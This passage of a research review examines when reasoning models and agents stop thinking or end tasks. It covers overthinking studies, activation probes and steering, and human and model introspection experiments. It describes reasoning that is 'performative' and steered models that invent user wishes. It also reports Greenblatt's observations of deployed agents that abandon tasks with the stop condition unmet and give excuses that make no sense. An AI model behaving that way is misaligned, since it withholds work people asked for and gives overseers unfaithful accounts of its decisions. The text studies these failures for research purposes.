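A forced answer that stays the same for a while may still differ from the model's final answer. Min and colleagues found that the first time a model gave the same forced answer at three cuts in a row, that answer was wrong in 64% of cases. When they waited instead for the model to assign its forced answer a probability above 95%, it was wrong in 44%. Models left to continue corrected 55% of the errors under the first rule and 42% under the second, so a model that wrote "let me double-check" at one of those points would have had good reason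 to.

Min and colleagues then built a more careful stopping rule. It detects paragraphs that only repeat earlier ones, and usually stops there only if the forced answers are also stable and confident. This cut token use by 26.2% on average without lowering accuracy. A better rule might cut more, but 26.2% is a safer estimate of the waste than 41–52%.

Other studies compare the final answer with the best answer forced during reasoning. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off at several points and forced 16 answers at each. On average across six models, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its measured peak, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

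Part of that drop probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of thirty cuts, the best of the thirty measurements would average about 75%, and accuracy would seem to fall by 25 points when nothing had changed. The measured drop was smallest (1.8 points) on a mathematics benchmark where such models get most answers right, so chance can't raise the best measurement much. It was largest (17.0 points) on graduate-level science questions, though thinking too long may actually do more harm there.

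The same problem affects studies that stop at the first correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found that stopping there would raise accuracy on questions about images by nearly 10 points on average. Lucky guesses could account for some of the gain, since a model guessing independently among four options at ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. But luck can't be the main explanation, because models lost a correct answer more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), and lucky guesses are rarer without options to choose from.

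### The answer now and the answer at the end

Whether to stop thinking depends on two probabilities, which Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate. The commitment πₜ is the probability that the answer the model would give if stopped at point t is correct. The verdict Φₜ is the probability that the answer it will end with is correct if it keeps reasoning. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict. The two are related by

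πₜ − Φₜ = −E[ bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … | everything written up to t ]

where bₛ is the change in the commitment that one should expect between point s and the next. In words, the gap between the two probabilities equals the accuracy that the model can expect to lose by continuing.

Two chains of thought can each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer but differ in whether stopping now would help. Suppose the current answer in the first has a 75% chance of being right, and the next two paragraphs are expected to lower that by 10 and then 15 points. Stopping now gains 25 points. If the current answer in the second has a 25% chance, and the next two paragraphs are expected to raise it by 10 and then 15 points, stopping now loses 25. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer will be right would give 50% for both, so its output couldn't be used to decide which one to stop. Its forecast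 also wouldn't gradually fall as the first chain went wrong, because a good forecast already includes the expected drop.

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters would have answered correctly if forced to answer immediately. They chose the points without looking at how the original reasoning ended, and had the model continue reasoning four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original reasoning had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one.

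The 3.6 points don't mean that checking is a bad idea, because every one of these runs started from a correct answer and continuing could only keep it or lose it. A model in the middle of a problem has no answer key, and some of the answers it checks will be wrong. Zhou and colleagues followed all the chains of thought that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The forced answers from these chains improved by 8.5 points in the small model and by 20.0 in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

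Yet the average accuracy of unfinished chains fell over the same stretch. The model finishes easy problems early, so a growing share of the remaining chains are for hard problems. Agent logs can be misread in the same way. Long runs may fail more often than short ones simply because hard tasks take longer, so a higher failure rate alone doesn't show that the extra steps did any harm.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a forced answer matches the answer the model would eventually give. At 90 of the points with a correct answer, they inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to notice an error and named a wrong answer as the right one. An answer forced immediately afterward was correct only 32.2% of the time and matched the inserted wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When the model could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without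 the insertion. The forced answer mostly reflected the last thing in the text, and the model needed further reasoning to recover the correct answer.

### The probability of ending the thinking

Reasoning models end their thinking by producing a special marker. At every point, the model assigns this marker a probability, which anyone running an open model can read. This probability is the closest available measurement of the stop decision, since it is P(stop | h) from the first section applied to thinking. An experimenter could change a fact and measure the effect at a given point without sampling hundreds of runs.

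Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, look at the end of each sentence and compare the marker with the most likely other token. They stop the thinking when

log( p(best other token) / p(end marker) ) ≤ τ

With τ = 0.1, their setting for most models, thinking stops once the other token is at most about 11% more likely than the marker. If the other token has a probability of 30% and the marker 28%, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.07 and the model stops thinking. If the marker's probability is 3% instead, the logarithm is 2.3 and the model continues.

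A model can be close to stopping and still need the reasoning it was about to write. Stopping Qwen3-4B-Thinking at a near tie on tool-use tasks cut its thinking by 22.6% and raised its accuracy slightly, from 84.3% to 86.6%. But on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2%. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on the tool-use tasks also fell, from 51.2% to 46.5%.

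In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of a model that derived the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They believe that models can recognize the right moment to stop, but that the usual way of generating text, sampling one token after another, hides this ability.

Their evidence comes from a search. Instead of writing a single chain of thought, the model extends several in parallel, and the software keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

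Φ(y) = (1/k) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

(This Φ is unrelated to the verdict above.) On 100 mathematics problems, keeping four candidates raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened the responses from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. With wider searches, the end marker consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared. Judging each candidate by its newest token alone shortened responses further but lowered accuracy to 79%.

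These results show that the model gives high probability to short, correct solutions as a whole. They are weaker evidence about a model that is already halfway through a long one. The search finds a different chain of thought by comparing candidates that a model writing normally never has available together. So if an agent writes "I should check this again" in an ordinary run, Huang and colleagues' result doesn't show that the run contained a signal to stop.

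### Reading the answer from activations

A probe doesn't interrupt the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from their activations up to a given point. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor model that identified which answer, if any, the text had reached by that point.

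On general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could not name the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text still reads like deliberation after the model has become confident. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap as the absolute difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227.

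Some of this gap may arise because people and models normally write the evidence before the answer, which isn't a false claim of doubt. The monitor was told not to work out the answer itself, so a paragraph that lists the evidence for option B before naming it counts as not having reached an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also finds that a model's preference usually forms before the answer appears in the text, and notes that the model often still has to write lines that the format requires.

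The mismatch also appears on harder questions and with other ways of measuring it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests whether internal signs that a model has committed to an answer appear at the same time as the answer in its text, using nine models and seven benchmarks. It divides the reasoning into parts, and the two measures agreed on only 61.9% of them. To check whether the internal signs mattered, the paper also removed the direction in activation space associated with the answer. This changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases for the most affected combination of model and benchmark, but for another combination the highest figure was 23%.

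Information can also be present without having much influence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* probes models just before they begin to reason. In five small models that were not trained specifically to reason, the probes predicted the final answer well on most tasks. They did worst on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the most. Steering the models by pushing their activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, more often than equally strong pushes in random directions.

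In GPT-OSS-20B, which does have reasoning training, the probe was again accurate on a task about spotting anachronisms, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than a random push did. The answer may have depended mainly on the written reasoning, or this form of steering may have been too crude for that model. Either way, a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe finds.

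### Decoding a tool call before the reasoning about it

For agents, the more relevant choice is whether to act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between calling a tool and replying without one. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The available tools suited the request in some cases but not in others.

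A simple probe read the activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given a random case that ended in a tool call and a random case that didn't, the probe scored the first as more likely to end in a call more than 90% of the time, for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions agreed with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. Between those two points, probe accuracy dipped early and then recovered.

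This doesn't yet mean that the model had decided. Like the earlier probe for whether a model needed a calculator, this one may have picked up a feature of the request, here how well the tools fit it. To find out whether the signal had any effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it. They averaged the activations before reasoning for cases with and without a tool call, took the difference v, and added it to the model's activations h:

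h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes toward calling a tool and a negative α pushes away from it. At the strongest settings, these were the shares of choices that flipped, out of 100 cases each:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call | Pushed toward a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

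A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. The signal therefore does influence tool calls, at least when someone amplifies it.

When steering changed a model's decision, its explanation changed to fit the new one. In one example, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model said that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that it only had the volume tool, and that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two judge models compared such responses with the originals. They agreed on a label for 58 cases in which steering switched Qwen3-4B to a tool call on When2Call, and 53 of these contained invented facts, default values or user wishes.

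Steering in the other direction produced doubt. When asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searched right away. Under steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, questioning whether it needed the state as well as the city, and told the user that the request was incomplete. The model didn't mention the steering that caused this doubt. Still, the steering may have worked partly by making the model write that the state was missing, which then led it not to search.

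The experiment can't rule this out, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model was reasoning and answering. They showed that sustained steering changes the choice, but not that the model's state before the first word had already fixed it. The reasoning text may matter, since Qwen3-4B changed its choice in only 18–29% of cases under the strongest steering with reasoning switched off, compared with 26–62% with it on. A cleaner test would add the vector only before the first word.

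Longer deliberation does not show that the choice is still open. In the When2Call cases where the push away from a tool did not change Qwen3-4B's decision, the model's reasoning still grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average.

None of these experiments decoded an agent's decision to end a task. *The Agent Knew* (2026) steers agents away from unauthorized actions, using a method that would also suit this decision. It samples several continuations from the same state, groups them by what the agent did, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. Because both groups share the same history, the difference can't simply reflect the agent's task or how long it had been working. For a stop decision, one group would contain the continuations that ended the task and the other those that went on. Steering in a random direction with equal strength should serve as a control, as it does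 in that paper.

### Whether a settled answer makes the doubt false

The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict the model's own final answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a good probe gives a 99% chance that the model will finish with option B, and the model then writes "I'm not sure, let me double-check". The stated doubt could still be real, just as a student with no better idea may be nearly certain to hand in B but think it has only a 60% chance of being right. Contradicting the doubt would require measuring the model's confidence that B is correct, not only the chance that it will stick with B.

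A check can also be worth making even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model's current answers are right 80% of the time. Checking makes 3.6% of the right answers wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' measurement, and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, a figure chosen for illustration. Accuracy then rises to about 85%, although in 89% of cases the check doesn't change whether the answer is right. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that nearly all the checking was for show.

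Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point. Such passages were rarer when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. They did not consistently coincide with the shifts, so a "wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that anything changed at that sentence.

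A model's doubt, like its worry about running out of room, can be real without being the reason it continues. The model may have learned in training to check every answer once, however certain it is. To test this, researchers could add a calculator result that confirms the sum the model is about to check, then measure the probability of the end marker. If that probability stays low and the model still writes "let me double-check", the phrase is more likely a habit.

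## What people and models can report about their own decisions

When a model writes "let me double-check" out of habit, the stated reason isn't what keeps it going. People also give reasons that aren't what drives them, and psychologists documented this long before language models existed. Some of the tests researchers now run on models closely resemble those earlier tests on people.

### How people explain their choices

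In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

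Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to swing one of them like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint.

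According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice don't look up what happened in their minds. They judge which causes would plausibly lead to such a choice, much as an outsider would. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Participants read a job application in which five facts varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, the observers, never saw the application and only guessed how facts of this kind would influence such ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

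| Rating | Participants' reports and the facts' real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows what counts as a sign of it, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

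Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better. Shoppers in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment is a poor basis for distrusting introspection, because using it that way misunderstands what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper could be right that the last pair felt softest to her without knowing that it felt softest because it came last. Hints may work on models in a similar way, by biasing many small steps that the model then describes correctly.

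### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

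Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of the 354 trials where the photos were switched (13%). Counting those who said afterward that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Their explanations for the swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked the blonde woman. Others still fit the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her for her smile.

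The experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients in the 1970s gives an even clearer case, because the experimenters knew that the speaking part of the brain lacked the relevant information. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This shows that a person can make up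 a reason when the speaking part of the brain lacks the real one, but because such patients are rare, it is weak evidence of how often healthy people do this.

### When people's reports are better

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the accuracy of a report depends on what it is about and when people give it. People who think aloud during a task can report what is in their short-term memory without much effect on how they do the task. People asked afterward why they did something often have to infer the answer. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that their studies covered only questions asked seconds or minutes after a response, and that interrupting people during the process might give better results.

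An agent's chain of thought is a little like a person thinking aloud, and its closing report is like a person answering questions afterward. The comparison is imperfect because what the agent writes also becomes input to its next step, and its developers may have trained it to write in a certain way.

Better questions can also help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, they detected the swap in 80% of cases, which shows that they could recall much more about the choice than they normally would. However, a person can notice the swap by knowing which face they picked, without knowing why they picked it.

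*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reasons with their behavior more directly. In five studies, participants chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process they inferred from the pattern of choices. People were often right, and they were more accurate than informed observers, so their reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The choices involved attributes that people expect to matter, such as a home's size and price. An agent's decision to stop could resemble these choices if the agent weighs the resources another search would use against its chance of success, or it could be closer to the stocking experiment if it depends on how long the history has become.

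### Continuing because of what one has already spent

The human finding closest to over-persistence is the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already put money or effort into it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested it on 60 people buying season tickets at a university theater. They randomly charged each person the full $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Everyone had already paid and the plays were the same, so the price gave nobody a reason to attend. The difference disappeared in the second half.

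Arkes and Blumer counted ticket stubs and didn't ask people why they came, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone cited the sunk cost. If someone had said "I paid for it, so I should go", the reason might well have been faithful, though not good. It would also have been weak evidence of introspection, because everyone knows that people like to use what they have paid for. An agent that writes "after six searches I should see this through" could likewise be reporting a real influence or repeating something people often say.

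### Testing whether a model knows itself better than others do

For models, Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers has become the test for privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer can't. Researchers collect records of how model A behaves, train both A and another model B on them, and ask both to predict what A will do in new cases. The advantage is

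accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

If model A predicts its own behavior clearly better than model B does from records of A's behavior, A may be using information that the records don't contain. If they predict it equally well, A's answers about itself could come from general knowledge of how models like A behave. Because B may simply be worse at making predictions, a careful experiment also swaps the models' roles.

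Felix Binder and colleagues made this test well known in 2024. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and found that the models did this better than other models trained on the same data. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models are better at modeling themselves, but says this is because they have learned the right set of concepts. On that view, the advantage doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

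Other results are mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether a sentence had been written at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' grammar judgments likewise matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to explain three aspects of a target model's internal workings, including which parts of the input affected its answer, and found that the target model explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. Mayne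 and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations have an advantage over another model's also held for the Gemma 3 models, which produce no separate reasoning that they could consult.

### Changing what the model has in mind

Lindsey's main experiments at Anthropic used concept injection, which puts a known state into the model. The experimenters find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and false alarms were very rare. In some successful cases, the model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it can't have inferred this from its own text.

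Another of these experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. The experimenters put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state. The people in the photograph experiment mostly failed to make the same kind of check against their earlier choice.

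If an agent's harness ended a task in the agent's name and someone then asked the agent why it gave up, noticing that it hadn't made the decision would be a useful first step. The injection experiments don't test the harder task of working out which of many facts in the history led to a decision the agent did make. It also remains unclear whether models have privileged access to even simple internal signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report such signals and found that the reports relied on parts of the model that also detect injected concepts, but it draws no conclusion about privileged access in models without this training.

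### Training in a preference and asking about it

Experimenters can also give a model a known reason for its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each imaginary decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. A choice between two homes, for example, might depend on weights for daylight and quiet. The experimenters trained models on 5,000 choices that followed from these weights but never showed them the weights. The models' later choices matched the weights well (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87), so the experimenters knew what drove those choices. When asked, the models reported the weights with accuracy well above chance.

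This experiment comes closer than most to testing a stated reason against a known right answer. But a weight is a lasting tendency, so the model could work it out by imagining a few choices and noting which option it prefers, without any access to how it made a particular decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also found that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only a representation of the input did as well as the models, so a correct report in such cases can come from the question alone.

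The design would suit decisions to stop. Researchers could train an agent to stop when the cost of a search exceeds a certain share of the answer's value, without ever stating that share, and then ask the agent to name it. A correct report would show only that the agent knows its usual rule, since a particular run might have ended for another reason.

### Finding real causes by editing prompts

Most of these tests use causes that the experimenters chose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for causes nobody planted. It was a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and it works in four steps:

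1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one after another, and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

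In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Removing all the surrounding code or adding a comment to explain what the parameters really do made little difference. The misleading names therefore seem to have caused the error.

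Another case closely resembles the stocking experiment. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the explanations as correct, because a model wrote them and many may be incomplete. They count an edit as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave out cases in between.

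#### Tools that read activations

The researchers first used these results to test three tools that describe a model's activations in words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the chance that a given edit would change the behavior, with one of the tools or with none. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a random edit that changed the behavior got a higher estimate than a random one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On Gemma's behaviors, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's estimates either, and two of the three made Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse.

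The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. An explicit causal link between the two appeared in one tool's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An agent's activations could show that it had registered a nearly spent budget when it stopped, without showing that it stopped for that reason. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They add that the behaviors they studied were mostly simple, and that the tools may do better on more elaborate ones.

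#### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The researchers next trained two models on the experiments. Each model was given one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behavior. Qwen3-8B was trained on investigations by Opus, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B was trained on investigations it had run on itself.

Both models improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, which the training data didn't target. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model never predicted a change before training, and afterward it still predicted one in only 11% of the cases where the opinion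 had mattered.

Training the models to answer open-ended questions about why they had done something was less successful. When explaining its answers to questions with hints, the larger model improved from 59% to 68% at citing the hint when it had mattered and omitting it when it hadn't. The smaller model didn't improve. On new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations help with prediction, but their models were classifying cases described by a few listed features, which may be easier to explain than odd behavior in a long conversation.

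#### No sign of privileged access

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 predictions about one of the two models (the target), then did the same with the other as the target. In both cases, the non-target model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target itself did. Opus predicted it about as well without this training, only by reading the conversations.

Binder and colleagues had also found no privileged access on questions about hints, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did find it, using the same two models as CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training data before it appears on such varied behavior.

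A later experiment found a large advantage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. Some of the training used CHIVE's method. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the same computation. On tests such as whether the assistant had lied or had changed its verdict to please a user, the average scores were:

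| Who judged the assistant's behavior | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| A more capable outside model without this training | 0.828 |
| The assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The observer beat the two trained outsiders by more than 0.2, but that gap may overstate its privileged access. An outside model with no training for the task did much better than both outsiders, so they may just have been poor judges. The observer beat this stronger model by 0.08, and some of that lead may come from training. A fairer test would train the stronger model on the same data.

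The result is more encouraging for training a model than for asking an ordinary one. After the observer's training, the assistant's own answers to follow-up questions scored 0.892, up from 0.776, although the assistant role was not trained to answer them. The cause is unclear because the training also changed the assistant's behavior.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also propose the edit itself. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to solve a problem and then revise it so that their answer would change to a specified one. They then gave the revised problem to the same model to see whether it gave that answer.

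In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The model had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and when it solved its own revised problem it answered 26. (A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

Across seven models, mostly from 2024, the revised mathematics problems led to the intended answer only 0–13% of the time. Those failures may reflect weak arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge, because the model has to construct a problem with a given solution. When the task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, all but one model succeeded 84–99% of the time. But a model can turn a positive review into a negative one just by knowing what negative reviews sound like.

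The success rate also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context. For one version of Mistral, the rate on mathematics problems was 0% when it solved the revised problem without that context and 86% when the context included its original answer and the request for a new one. With the context included, the model probably gave the answer the experimenters had requested, so asking a model to confirm its own explanation in the same conversation is a poor check.

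A model can correctly name a change to its input that would alter its decision, yet reveal little about where the decision switches. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk and would switch to low risk at 110. If it answers that a reading of 80 would have changed the rating, it is right, but 80 is far below the point where the rating switches. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models typically propose changes that are larger than necessary, like this one. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to propose one that was too small to alter the decision. Telling them to predict their own response first didn't help significantly.

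### "What would have made you stop?"

None of these studies asked an agent this question about a decision to stop, so applying their results to such decisions is an inference. An agent that has searched eight times could answer, "I would have stopped if I had found the answer." That is probably true, but finding the answer is such an obvious reason to stop that we learn little from it. "I would have stopped after five useless results in a row" is more informative and easier to disprove. In the experiment with the broken search tool, Qwen3-8B almost never answered after five such results, so this claim would have been false for that model.

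To test the agent's claim, researchers have to fork the run by copying it at a step before the claim and continuing the copies under different conditions. If the copies contained the claim, an agent that had just said it would stop might stop to be consistent, as Mistral apparently did with its mathematics problems.

In CHIVE, training helped most on yes-or-no questions about a particular change, so these may work better than open questions. But Qwen3-8B always said yes, so it would have looked perfect if researchers had asked only about hints that mattered. If an agent says it would have stopped had the tests passed, evaluators should also ask it about changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different file name. If it says those would have stopped it too, its first answer is weak evidence of what drives it.

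It also makes sense to give the same log and questions to another model. If both models predict the agent's stops equally well, the agent's answers may still be correct, but there is no reason to trust them more than the other model's. The other model would also be easier to question about a run that has ended, and it has no earlier statements of its own to stay consistent with.

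## What is seen in deployed agents

In the experiments so far, researchers set up the situations in which agents had to stop or continue. People who use agents for real work also see them stop outside any test, and see whatever reasons the agents give. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described many such stops in long tasks he had given mostly to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's reports on later Claude models describe similar behavior and add some evidence from inside the models.

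### Stopping with the condition unmet

Greenblatt complains that agents make up poor reasons for ending a task, skip large parts of it and ignore instructions to be thorough. He sees this most on big, difficult tasks that nobody has split into smaller ones. It also happens when the agent only has to improve an easily measured number, especially if that number hasn't improved for a while.

Sometimes he told agents exactly when they were allowed to stop. Some of them checked the condition, found that it wasn't met, and stopped anyway, giving an excuse that made no sense or plainly violated the instruction. He thought they would have made more progress by continuing. If the check was sincere, these agents can't have stopped because they thought the condition was met. The excuse could still be faithful, since an agent may really stop for a terrible reason.

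Greenblatt doesn't think the agents are deceiving anyone on purpose. They seem unaware of the problem as it happens, though they often recognize that the behavior isn't desirable if he asks. Their answer is weak evidence about the earlier decision, because a model can judge its own log as any other reader would.

### Five possible causes

Greenblatt suggests five explanations, most of which involve reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The explanations differ in when they predict agents will stop.

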